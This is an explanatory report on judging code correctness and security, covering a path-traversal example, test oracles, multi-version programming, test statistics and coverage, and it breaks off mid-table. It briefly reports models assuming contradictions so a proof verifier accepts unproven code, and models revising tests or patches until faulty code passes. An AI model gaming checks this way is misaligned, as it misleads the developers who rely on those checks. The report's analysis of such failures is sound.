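# Judging Whether Code Is Correct and Secure, Compared with Writing It

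## What checking code means, and what can check it

Checking code means deciding whether a program is fit to use. People do it by running the program, by reading it, and by using other programs to look for faults. Checking matters more now that coding agents (AI systems that read a code base, edit its files and run commands to complete a programming task) write code faster than people can review it, which is the problem *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) starts from. The problem is manageable if checking takes far less effort than writing. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the observation that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Code seems to be one of these tasks because a machine can reject a bad program in seconds, but it is less clear whether a machine can also recognise a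 good one.

### The basic terms

A program is text in a formal language that a computer can carry out. A compiler translates this text into instructions for the machine and rejects text that breaks the language's rules, for instance with an unmatched bracket. A specification is a statement of what the program must and must not do. It may be a mathematical formula, a published standard or one sentence in an email.

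ISTQB's *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing* defines a defect as a deficiency in a piece of work where the work does not meet its requirements or specifications. Code can therefore be defective only relative to a specification, written or tacit. A vulnerability is a kind of defect. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as a flaw or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. Several of the broader definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry add that the exploit violates the system's security policy, which is also a specification.

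A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The source of the expected result is called the test's oracle. A test suite is a finite collection of tests. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, part of a guide to what software engineers should know, states in its definition of testing that a program can usually meet infinitely many situations, so a test suite can cover only some of them.

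Most programming work changes existing code. A patch is a proposed change, and a pull request is a patch submitted for review. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the author proposes the change instead of merging it directly so that colleagues can first comment on particular lines. Code review is the process of colleagues reading the proposed change.

### A function that guards a directory

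Suppose a web server needs a function that opens files for visitors, but only files inside one directory, /safedir. A programmer or a coding agent writes this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(path)
```

A function meant to open only files in /safedir checks that the path begins with /safedir/. It compiles, opens /safedir/report.txt, and refuses /etc/passwd, where Unix systems list their user accounts. But two dots in a path stand for the directory above, so /safedir/../etc/passwd passes the check. The operating system works out the dots only after the function has approved the path, and then opens /etc/passwd.

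Security engineers call this path traversal. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as *CWE-22* and includes an example of nearly the same mistake. A Java program deletes a file if its path starts with "/safe_dir/", so an attacker can submit "/safe_dir/../important.dat" to delete a file outside that directory.

The function has another hole, which was also found in a real product. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* (2025), a security blog post, describes finding it in the source code of a tool that gives AI assistants access to directories the user chooses. The tool compared the beginnings of paths, so a user who allowed /mnt/finance/data also allowed /mnt/finance/data-archived and any other neighbour whose name began the same way. The public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), rates the severity 7.3, or "High". The example function opens everything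 in /safedir-archived for the same reason.

Asking whether code is good combines three questions, which have different answers for this function. It does what its users asked, since it opens the files in /safedir. It does not refuse what it must refuse. Other people can probably maintain it because it is four plain lines, though anyone who moves the directory will have to find the name inside the code.

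Serious software can also pass one kind of check and fail another. Philipp had agents write cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a language designed for mathematical proof, and a proof tool established 49,280 separate claims about the collection. The code was still untidy. In one module the agent had copied the same logic across several variants instead of sharing it, and some comments did not match the code beside them. In *KVerus* (2026), which describes a system that generates proofs for Rust programs, the proof tool checks the code against the written specification, and human reviewers then judge whether that specification is appropriate and whether the result is readable and maintainable.

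### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

In this report, a checker is anything that takes in code and returns a verdict. It makes a false acceptance when it passes code that is wrong or insecure, and raises a false alarm when it rejects or flags code that is acceptable. A checker could avoid all false alarms by accepting everything, or all false acceptances by rejecting everything, so a figure for one error means little without a figure for the other.

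How far a team can trust the code a checker accepts depends on the share of incoming patches that are bad, as well as on the checker's rates of accepting bad patches and rejecting good ones. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of bad patches and rejects 5% of good ones. If 200 of 1,000 patches are bad, it accepts 20 bad ones and 760 good ones, so about one accepted patch in 39 is bad. If 800 of the 1,000 are bad, the same checker accepts 80 bad ones and 190 good ones, so about three in ten accepted patches are bad.

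Measuring these errors requires a more reliable way to tell which programs are faulty, but people often have only the verdicts. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) ran several kinds of checker on 8,918 C++ programs, some written by people and some by AI models. Sanitizers, which watch a running program for faults such as illegal memory access, reported problems in 15.5% of the AI programs that had at least one test to run, against 4.3% of the human ones. Clang-tidy, which analyses code without running it (static analysis), flagged 59.2% of the human programs but only 28% to 34% of the AI ones, a difference the study could not explain. A formal verifier reported violations in more than half of each group, counting only the programs on which it reached a conclusion. AI code could therefore look better or worse than human code, depending on the tool. None of these percentages is an error rate, because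 a flag may mark a real violation or a false alarm, and the tools checked for different things in partly different sets of programs.

### Why checking can be easier than writing

The optimistic case is that checking a program does not require knowing how to write or repair it. A compiler can point to the line where the types do not match without any information about what the program is for. A failing test shows that one input produces a wrong result, though the person who runs it may have no idea where the fault is. Anyone can confirm a reproducible crash by running the program on the same input.

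*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) argues that this quick, precise feedback explains why machine learning has made steadier progress on code than on most other tasks. Zhao sorts tasks into five levels by the quality of their feedback. Compilation, type checking and formal proof checking are at the top because every attempt gets an immediate, definite verdict. Program testing is one level down because tests can eventually show that a program is wrong but can never confirm that it is right.

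A program P is correct if, for every permitted input x, the result P(x) satisfies the specification, so a single input that fails proves P incorrect. Finding such an input may take months, but confirming that it fails takes only one run. The path /safedir/../etc/passwd is such an input, and a person who has never read the function can use it to show that the function is broken.

### Why checking can be harder

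The "for every" claim has to hold before anyone can safely accept the program, but no one can run the program on every input. If a path continues /safedir/ with exactly twenty more characters, each an upper- or lowercase English letter, a digit, a dot or a slash, there are 64 possibilities for each character and 64²⁰ possible paths, or about 10³⁶. Running them all at a billion tests a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. Most of these paths behave alike, so testers choose representatives, but to choose one with two dots in it, they must already suspect that dots matter.

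A reader of the code does not have to run it, but must work out what it was meant to do. The author knew, or should have known, what callers would pass in and what must never happen. The reader has only four lines of text, which do not rule out that the owner wanted visitors to see /safedir-archived as well. For Anthropic's tool, the documentation helped because the setting was named "allowedDirectories", while the code checked only how a path began.

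Attempts to fix the function show how much a reviewer needs to know. Testing for "/safedir/", with a slash at the end, excludes the neighbouring directory but still lets a path escape through "..". Switching to `PurePath.is_relative_to()`, Python's method for checking whether one path lies under another, has the same result. Gale (2024), in *Explain that `PurePath.is_relative_to()` is purely lexical*, added a warning to Python's documentation that this method only compares text and gives ".." no special treatment.

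MITRE advises resolving the path first, including any dots, and then validating the result. An example under the heading "Correct" in the security guidelines of OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, resolved the path but then applied the same startswith test, which still accepts paths in the neighbouring directory. A rework of the example accidentally left some of these startswith calls in place, and a correction to OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal* removed them in July 2021.

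Even a version that resolves the path and compares whole directory names can fail. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), a post on the Go programming language's blog, explains that an attacker who can write to part of the file system may replace part of the path with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, after the check but before the program opens the file. Go's developers responded by adding an operation that opens files relative to a fixed directory and refuses any path or link that leads out of it. The operation still follows bind mounts, which make one directory's contents available inside another, because only administrators can create them and the designers were not trying to defend against administrators.

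Every version in this series opens /safedir/report.txt and refuses /etc/passwd. Writing a correct version takes the same knowledge as reviewing one, so in this example checking is no harder than writing correct code. But it is harder than writing code that only looks correct, which is what a reviewer has to guard against.

*WybeCoder* (2026), which has language models write programs together with proofs, gives some idea of how far apart the two standards are. As the models made more attempts on two sets of problems, their success on tests rose quickly towards 100%, while their success at proving programs correct rose much more slowly. Some of that gap may be correct programs without a finished proof, so the gap does not measure how many wrong programs passed their tests.

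### Which checkers catch the defect

A compiler accepts the /safedir function, which compares the path with another piece of text, because no rule of the language concerns directories. The two obvious tests also pass, but a third test with the dotted path fails. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, may well produce such a path, but the program doesn't crash when that happens, so the fuzzer needs an additional rule that counts opening an outside file as a failure.

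MITRE rates automated static analysis as highly effective against path traversal, but cautions that tools may need tuning to set aside findings that only an administrator could exploit. These tools usually trace text from an untrusted source to a sensitive operation, here from the visitor to the opening of a file. A tool that counts any prefix test along the way as a safeguard will wrongly accept the flawed function, while one that counts no custom test as a safeguard will flag the function even after it has been properly repaired.

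A proof checker examines a formal proof that code meets a formal specification on all inputs, so the result is only as useful as the specification. For example, a proof that every path a function opens begins with /safedir is useless if some of those paths lead to files outside that directory. If the specification instead requires every opened file to lie inside /safedir, no valid proof exists for that function. Philipp met this problem in a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof passed because no one had specified the order of the fields, and the error surfaced only when the program exchanged encrypted data with an independent implementation. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written code with proofs, reports that some models assumed a contradiction, from which anything follows, so the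 verifier accepted their code without evidence that it was correct. Proof checkers also reject correct code when its proof is incomplete.

Human readers have both caught this defect and missed it. The Embrace The Red post describes finding it in a quick reading, and another researcher, Elad Beber, had reported it earlier. OpenStack's contributors left it in a page about preventing path traversal. A language model reading code can also catch or miss the defect, and it can flag a version that is fine. If it gives a specific path, though, anyone can run the code on that path to check the claim.

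| Checker | What it needs as input | Result for the /safedir function |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Source code | Accepts it |
| Test | A program that runs, an input and an expected result | Accepts it, unless someone thought of the dotted path or the neighbouring directory |
| Static analyser | Source or compiled code, and rules for what counts as dangerous | Depends on whether the rules treat a prefix test as a safeguard |
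| Proof checker | Code, a formal specification and a proof | Accepts it if the specification concerns the text of the path; rejects it if the specification concerns the location of the file |
| Human reader | Code, knowledge of its purpose and surroundings, and time | Depends on whether the reader knows this kind of defect and looks for it |
| Model reader | Code and context as text, and an instruction | May catch it or miss it; a specific path makes the finding testable |

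## The oracle problem: knowing what a program should output

To test a program, someone has to know what it should output. This is easy for the /safedir example, because anyone who understands the request knows that the function must not open /etc/passwd. It is harder for a program that computes the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits. The program finishes immediately, but a tester cannot tell whether the eightieth digit is right without another way to compute it.

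William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978 for whatever determines what a program should output. Elaine Weyuker's "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982) concerned programs, such as a sine routine, that people write because they don't already know the answer.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects what a program did with a given input. Let D(a) mean that such an oracle accepts run a, and G(a) mean that an imaginary oracle that is always right accepts it. If D(a) implies G(a) for every run, D never accepts a wrong run, and if G(a) implies D(a) for every run, D never rejects a correct one. The survey notes that an oracle cannot in general have both properties.

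The survey sorts oracles by where the verdict comes from. A specified oracle compares behaviour with a formal statement of what the program must do. A derived oracle gets the expected behaviour from other material, such as an older version of the program or its documentation. An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge, for example that programs should not crash. Where none of these exists, a person, called a human oracle, has to judge the output. Of the 694 publications the survey counted from 1978 to 2012, 317 dealt with specified oracles and only 76 with implicit ones, even though practitioners seldom write formal specifications.

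### Assertions

An assertion is a condition in a program that must be true whenever execution reaches it. It is a small piece of specification that the computer can check. For example, a sorting function might end by asserting that no item in the result is smaller than the one before it. This check works on any list without anyone having to sort it by hand first.

A function that always returns an empty list also passes. The programmer can exclude it by also asserting that the result contains exactly the items of the input. For a list of numbers, the two conditions together fully describe sorting, but few programming tasks have such a short and complete description.

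An assertion can also be too strict. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of tests written by language models, gives the example of records that have the same sorting key. Unless the requirements specify that such records keep their original order, any order among them is valid, and a test that accepts only one order will reject correct functions.

### Crashes and fuzzing

A tester can recognize a crash as a fault without knowing what the program is meant to do. The same is true of an error reported by a sanitizer, even if the program keeps running and prints plausible output. Barr and colleagues point out that such implicit oracles apply to nearly all programs, though there are exceptions, such as a tool designed to provoke crashes.

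A reproducible crash is the easiest failure to judge, because anyone can confirm it and people rarely disagree about whether the program should have crashed. A crash that depends on the timing of parallel operations is harder to confirm, because the same input may not cause it on the next run.

Fuzzing uses implicit oracles on a large scale by generating inputs and keeping those that cause an anomaly. According to Barr and colleagues, this works because an implicit requirement usually holds for all inputs, whereas an explicit one tends to link particular inputs to particular outputs. If a fuzzer generated a million inputs and a person needed one minute to judge each output, judging them all would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A crash detector can check the same runs with almost no human effort.

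For the same reason, plain fuzzing finds only failures that have an implicit oracle. A sine routine that gets every digit wrong but never crashes would pass no matter how many inputs the fuzzer generated. To catch such errors, someone must first supply an oracle that can check the output for any generated input, as with the /safedir function. The two sorting assertions can do this for a sorting routine, and some of the derived oracles can do it for other programs.

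### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, checks whether a program's outputs for different inputs are consistent with each other. For example, sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so a tester can run a sine routine on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 (about 1.9076) and compare the results.

Suppose the routine computes x − x³/6, the first two terms of the infinite series for sine. It returns 0.9208 for the first input and 0.7507 for the second. The two should be equal, so the tester can tell that the routine is wrong without knowing the correct value (0.9438).

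A routine that always returns 0 satisfies the relation for every x, and so does one that returns 2 sin(x). A second relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, catches both, since the left side is 0 for the first and 4 for the second. But a routine that returns −sin(x) passes both relations, and exposing it requires an ordinary test with a known answer, such as sin(π/2) = 1. Rounding complicates all these comparisons. If the tester allows too little difference between the two sides, correct routines fail, and if too much, small errors get through.

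Relations don't have to involve arithmetic. Barr and colleagues describe how search engines can be tested without knowing which pages are correct, because a search for pages matching either of two queries should return at least as many pages as a search for one of them. However, people usually have to find such relations themselves, and Barr and colleagues consider automating this step the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing.

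### Older versions and second implementations

In regression testing, programmers run the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and look for differences, treating the old version as the oracle. *Hallucination to Consensus* (2025), which uses language models to generate tests for Java programs, describes such oracles as effective at detecting changes in behaviour but limited in checking whether the behaviour is intended. With the /safedir function, a change that left the hole open would pass, while a proper repair would fail because the new version refuses the dotted path that the old one opened.

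Testers can also compare the program with a separately written program for the same task, which is a form of differential testing. Davis and Weyuker called the second program a pseudo-oracle. This method can find errors that proofs have missed, since Philipp's SSH program, with its swapped fields, failed only when used with an independent implementation. When the two programs' results differ, the tester still does not know which program is wrong, and possibly neither is. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, note that two implementations may return different results that are both permissible, or may differ in how they treat inputs that the requirements do not cover.

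A more serious problem arises when the two programs agree on a wrong answer. How often this happens depends on whether separately written programs make independent mistakes.

### Whether independent programs fail independently

In the 1980s some engineers proposed testing safety-critical software by writing it twice and running both versions on many inputs. They would treat matching outputs as correct. Others proposed N-version programming, in which several versions run side by side in the finished system and the system uses the majority output. Both methods depend on two versions rarely failing on the same input.

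Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a small anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

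The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of inputs. To see whether the failures were independent, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i failed. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

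If programs fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) uses this to predict about 127 shared failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

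Their tables include an example of the risk in using a second program as an oracle. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of them too. The two programs may still have disagreed on some of these inputs, because each produced 241 results per input and a single wrong result counted as a failure. In the worst case, comparing the two programs would have revealed none of program 8's failures.

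Many of the shared mistakes were natural. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults.

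Comparing programs is still useful. Their tables add up to 18,962 failures, of which 15,206 happened on inputs that every other program handled correctly, although one poor program accounts for more than half of those 15,206. The experiment also covered only one small problem, with mostly inexperienced programmers. It refutes the assumption of independence for that problem but doesn't show how large the effect is elsewhere.

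In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle will contain them.

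Using a different vendor's agent did not reliably help, since 87 pairs of programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would be about 173. The share with no failures rose from 56% for single programs to 68% for groups of three.

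### People as oracles

Often there is no second program and no useful relation, so a person has to judge the output. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by giving people fewer, shorter or easier-to-understand tests. In one study that Barr and colleagues describe, people judged tests more quickly and accurately when the text in them resembled real words than when it was random.

People are also poor at spotting mistakes in expectations that a machine has guessed. The tool Daikon monitors a program as it runs and proposes rules that the program seems to follow, such as "this number is never negative". Some of the rules are wrong, because the program is faulty or because the runs didn't include a case that breaks the rule. Barr and colleagues report a study of Java programs in which people misjudged half of the incorrect rules. The same difficulty arises with language models, which now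 propose expected results in much greater numbers.

### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

A coding agent can write both the code and its tests, including the expected results. This largely solves the oracle problem if those results express what the user wanted, but if the agent derived them from the code, its tests will pass whether the code is right or wrong. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, therefore classifies model-written oracles by the source of their authority, which may be a specification, the existing code, an earlier version, human criteria or the model's own knowledge.

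Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured what happens when a test's expected output comes from the code itself. They took 145 pull requests from three large Python projects and introduced small faults into the changed code, such as reversed comparisons. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was then given the faulty code and wrote a test for the changed lines, with up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

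| Kind of test | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Does not distinguish them | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that expects this error. When a developer later repairs the fault, such a test fails, and the developer has to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues followed these tests through later changes to the projects, and 83% to 91% still enforced their fault at the end.

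The procedure explains much of this result. A model that has to revise its test until the code passes cannot end up with a test that reveals the fault. The few revealing tests in the table are ones the model failed to "fix" in time, and existing tools would have discarded them. Charoosaei and colleagues copied this procedure from those tools, so the risk is real, but the figures are little guide to what a model would do if it were free to report that the code looks wrong. The faults were also artificial, and no model had written them.

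Other work suggests that seeing faulty code itself makes a model write worse tests. Charoosaei and colleagues cite an experiment on short functions in which tests detected 25% of faults, but only about 14% when the model had written the tests from the faulty code. They also cite a study of 22,374 altered programs in which many tests still checked for the original program's behaviour after the alteration had changed it. Models may sometimes write tests for what a familiar program usually does, even when the code they are given does something else.

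The obvious remedy is to hide the code from the model. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026), models wrote oracles from plain-language requirements alone, and these oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. This is encouraging, but the study is a pilot and presents its findings as preliminary.

A model can still misread the request when it writes tests without seeing the code. Wu and colleagues warn that a new test can rest on the same reading of the problem that produced the faulty patch. For example, a model that takes "inside /safedir" to mean "beginning with /safedir" can write the flawed function in one session and, in another, a test that expects /safedir-archived/report.txt to open.

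## What a passing test suite shows

A test suite is a partial specification because it defines what the program must do only on the inputs it tests. The flawed /safedir function passed its two obvious tests, and so would a useless program that opens report.txt and refuses everything else.

### Dijkstra's remark

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs and needed tens of microseconds for each, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

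The argument depends on the number of inputs. As the newsletter post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, trying every input proves a function correct if it has finitely many. Testing every input to Dijkstra's circuit is now feasible. At a billion multiplications a second, all 2⁵⁴ would take about 208 days, and many machines could share the work. The /safedir example still has too many possible twenty-character paths to try them all.

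Dijkstra was also writing about programs as black boxes, which testers judge only by their outputs. His *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, from the same year, recommends studying a program's structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too. Combined with such an argument, a few tests can establish that the untested cases also work.

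Even if passing tests don't prove that a program is correct, they can still be good evidence that it rarely fails.

### How much a run of passes rules out

If a program fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it passes n tests drawn independently at random is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails on 1% of inputs would pass 300 such tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and one that fails more often would be even less likely to pass them all. Passing all 300 tests therefore rules out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. The probability that the program's failure rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable such programs usually are.

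A program with failure rate p passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of roughly 3/n. Ten passes rule out only failure rates above 26%, while 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1%. The 200 acceptance tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment gave a bound of about 1.5%. All 27 programs had failure rates within that bound on the million inputs that followed, but 21 of them turned out to have faults.

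Lowering the bound on a failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many tests, so testing cannot practically establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

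### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, distinguish testing to find failures from testing to gain confidence. Unusual inputs are good for provoking failures, but only typical inputs support an estimate of how the program will behave in daily use. Suppose a program fails on every name with an accent, and such names make up 0.1% of the test inputs but 10% of the inputs in use. There is a 74% chance that 300 tests will include no such name, even though the program will fail on at least one input in ten in use. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what testers can still claim when the two sets of inputs differ.

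The oracle must also detect every failure. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the probability of n passes is (1 − dp)ⁿ, so the tests bound dp instead of p. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the bound on p doubles from 1% to 2%. If d is zero, as when the oracle detects only crashes and a sine routine's only failures are wrong digits, the tests give no bound on p.

The third assumption is that nobody chose the program because it passed these tests. If a model writes 100 programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, about five of them will pass 300 tests by luck. A developer who keeps one of the five has a program no better than the other 95. Revising a program until it passes is riskier, because the revisions can fit the tests without fixing the fault. At the extreme, a program could store the 300 expected answers and compute nothing. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which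 22% of the patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the visible tests failed withheld ones. That share rose to 26% after the model revised its patches against the visible tests.

An attacker deliberately sends inputs unlike those in the tests. If a test path is /safedir/ followed by twenty random characters from the set of 64 used earlier, the random part has a one in 262,144 chance of starting with "../", the most direct way out of the directory. Three hundred such tests have about a 0.1% chance of including one that does. An attacker who knows about path traversal will try "../" first and can then use it on every request, even if ordinary visitors almost never trigger the failure.

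### What share of passing code is correct

A program with a low failure rate can still contain faults. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) contrast judging software by its estimated failure rate, which they call the "statistical" position, with looking for evidence that it has no faults, the "perfectionist" position. Someone who receives many programs or patches can ask how many of those that pass the tests are correct, which is closer to the perfectionist position.

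Let c be the share of candidates that are correct, a the share of correct candidates that pass, and b the share of wrong candidates that pass. Bayes' rule gives

P(correct | passes) = ca / (ca + (1 − c)b).

Suppose 600 of 1,000 candidates are correct, and all of these pass the tests, along with 25% of the 400 wrong ones. Then 700 candidates pass, and about 86% of them are correct. The odds that a candidate is correct are 1.5 to 1 before testing. Passing multiplies these odds by a/b, the pass rate of correct candidates divided by that of wrong ones. Here a/b is 4, so the odds become 6 to 1.

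*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports measured values of b. On average, 8.27% of incorrect solutions passed all the original tests for a problem, and 2.11% still passed after the researchers added generated tests. The table applies these rates to three values of c, assuming that every correct candidate passes.

| Share of candidates that are correct | Correct among passing, if 25% of wrong ones pass | If 8.27% pass | If 2.11% pass |
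|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.3% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 85.7% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 30.8% | 57.3% | 84.0% |

If only 10% of candidate programs are correct, about one in six of those that pass even the strictest suite in the table is wrong.

Stricter tests can also reject correct programs, and these percentages barely change when they do. On 134 of 257 problems, the generated tests lowered the pass rate of solutions that were supposed to be correct. If the tests wrongly rejected a fifth of correct candidates, the developer would lose 120 of every 600 good programs, but the 98.6% in the table would fall only to 98.3%.

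### Coverage and mutation testing

Developers rarely know b for their own test suite, so they use other measures of how thorough it is. The most common is code coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of its branches, such as the true and false sides of an `if`, that at least one test takes. For the code `if x < 0: x = -x`, a test with x = −3 runs every statement but takes only one of the two branches.

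The two obvious tests of the /safedir function reach 100% on both measures, since one makes it open a file and the other makes it refuse. They still miss the hole because the fault is a missing step, and coverage measures only code that exists. Hamlet and Taylor call missing logic the most common programmer mistake. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks the result, so a developer could delete every assertion from a passing suite without changing its coverage.

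*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested language models on writing formal conditions that a function's output must satisfy. Its hand-written tests covered every branch of the code, but additional generated tests found errors in 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 answers that had passed.

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, and puts one small fault in each, for example by changing < to ≤. A test that fails on a mutant kills it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. If the tool removes `not` from the /safedir function, both tests fail. If it shortens "/safedir" to "/safe" in the check, both still pass, which shows that the suite has no test for a path such as /safety/notes.txt. But the original, flawed function already rejects that path, so adding the test exposes neither of its holes. Mutants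 are small variations on the code as written, and they may not resemble the mistake its author made.

### Whether these measures predict fault detection

Large test suites tend to cover more code and find more faults because they contain more tests. To see whether coverage itself matters, researchers compare suites of the same size. Inozemtseva and Holmes did this in 2014 with 31,000 suites for five Java systems. *Silent Success* (2026) recounts that they found a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection and concluded that coverage should not be a quality target. However, their study used mutants rather than real faults.

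Researchers also dispute how well mutants stand in for real bugs. In 2014, René Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five Java programs and found that test suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, independently of coverage. But Papadakis and colleagues later found that the correlation could largely disappear once they controlled for suite size, according to Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*.

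*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises other studies, whose results are mixed. Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness in one large system and a strong one in another. Across 100 open-source Java projects, they found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs after release, but this is hard to interpret because widely used projects probably attract more bug reports. Chekam and colleagues found that mutation scores were more closely related to fault detection than other kinds of coverage were, and that detection improved markedly only at high levels of coverage.

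Zhao and colleagues repeated the two size-controlled studies with 101,123 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Among suites from the same model, the correlations of coverage with mutation score and with detection of real bugs were typically below 0.2. Across models, the correlation between average branch coverage and average mutation score was 0.82, though this rests on only 13 model configurations. Coverage may therefore help in choosing a model to write tests, but it is little help in choosing among that model's suites.

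Those figures come from tests that the models wrote after seeing the correct code. When the models saw the buggy version instead, coverage no longer reliably indicated whether their tests would find the bug. Mutation testing could not help in that case, because it uses only tests that pass on the existing code, which excludes any test that exposes the bug.

Low coverage is still a useful warning, since tests cannot find a fault in code they never run, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the code works.

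### What happened when researchers added tests

HumanEval, once a standard benchmark for AI-written code, has 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a system called EvalPlus to find out how many wrong answers pass these tests. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per task, then altered these automatically to produce many more. They got the expected outputs by running reference solutions that they had carefully rewritten. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task.

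One task asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's function sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The original tests happened not to reveal this error, but using [6, 8, 1] for both lists did. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the original reference solutions. One rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because of a missing pair of brackets, even though it had passed all the tests for its task.

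GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means that 20 of the 145 answers that had passed were wrong. GPT-4 gave 39 wrong answers in total, so the original tests had accepted 51% of them. The figure was 27% for ChatGPT (16 of 60) and 7% for StarCoder, a weaker model (8 of 116). So b in Bayes' rule depends on which model wrote the code as well as on the tests, probably because a stronger model's wrong answers are more often nearly right. A team that measures b on one model's mistakes may trust its tests too much when it switches to a better model.

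Liu and colleagues also tried to shrink the extended suite without reducing its ability to catch faulty code, which allows a direct comparison of coverage and mutation testing. They kept the original tests and added only as many new ones as each criterion required.

| Tests | Average number per task | GPT-4 score | ChatGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
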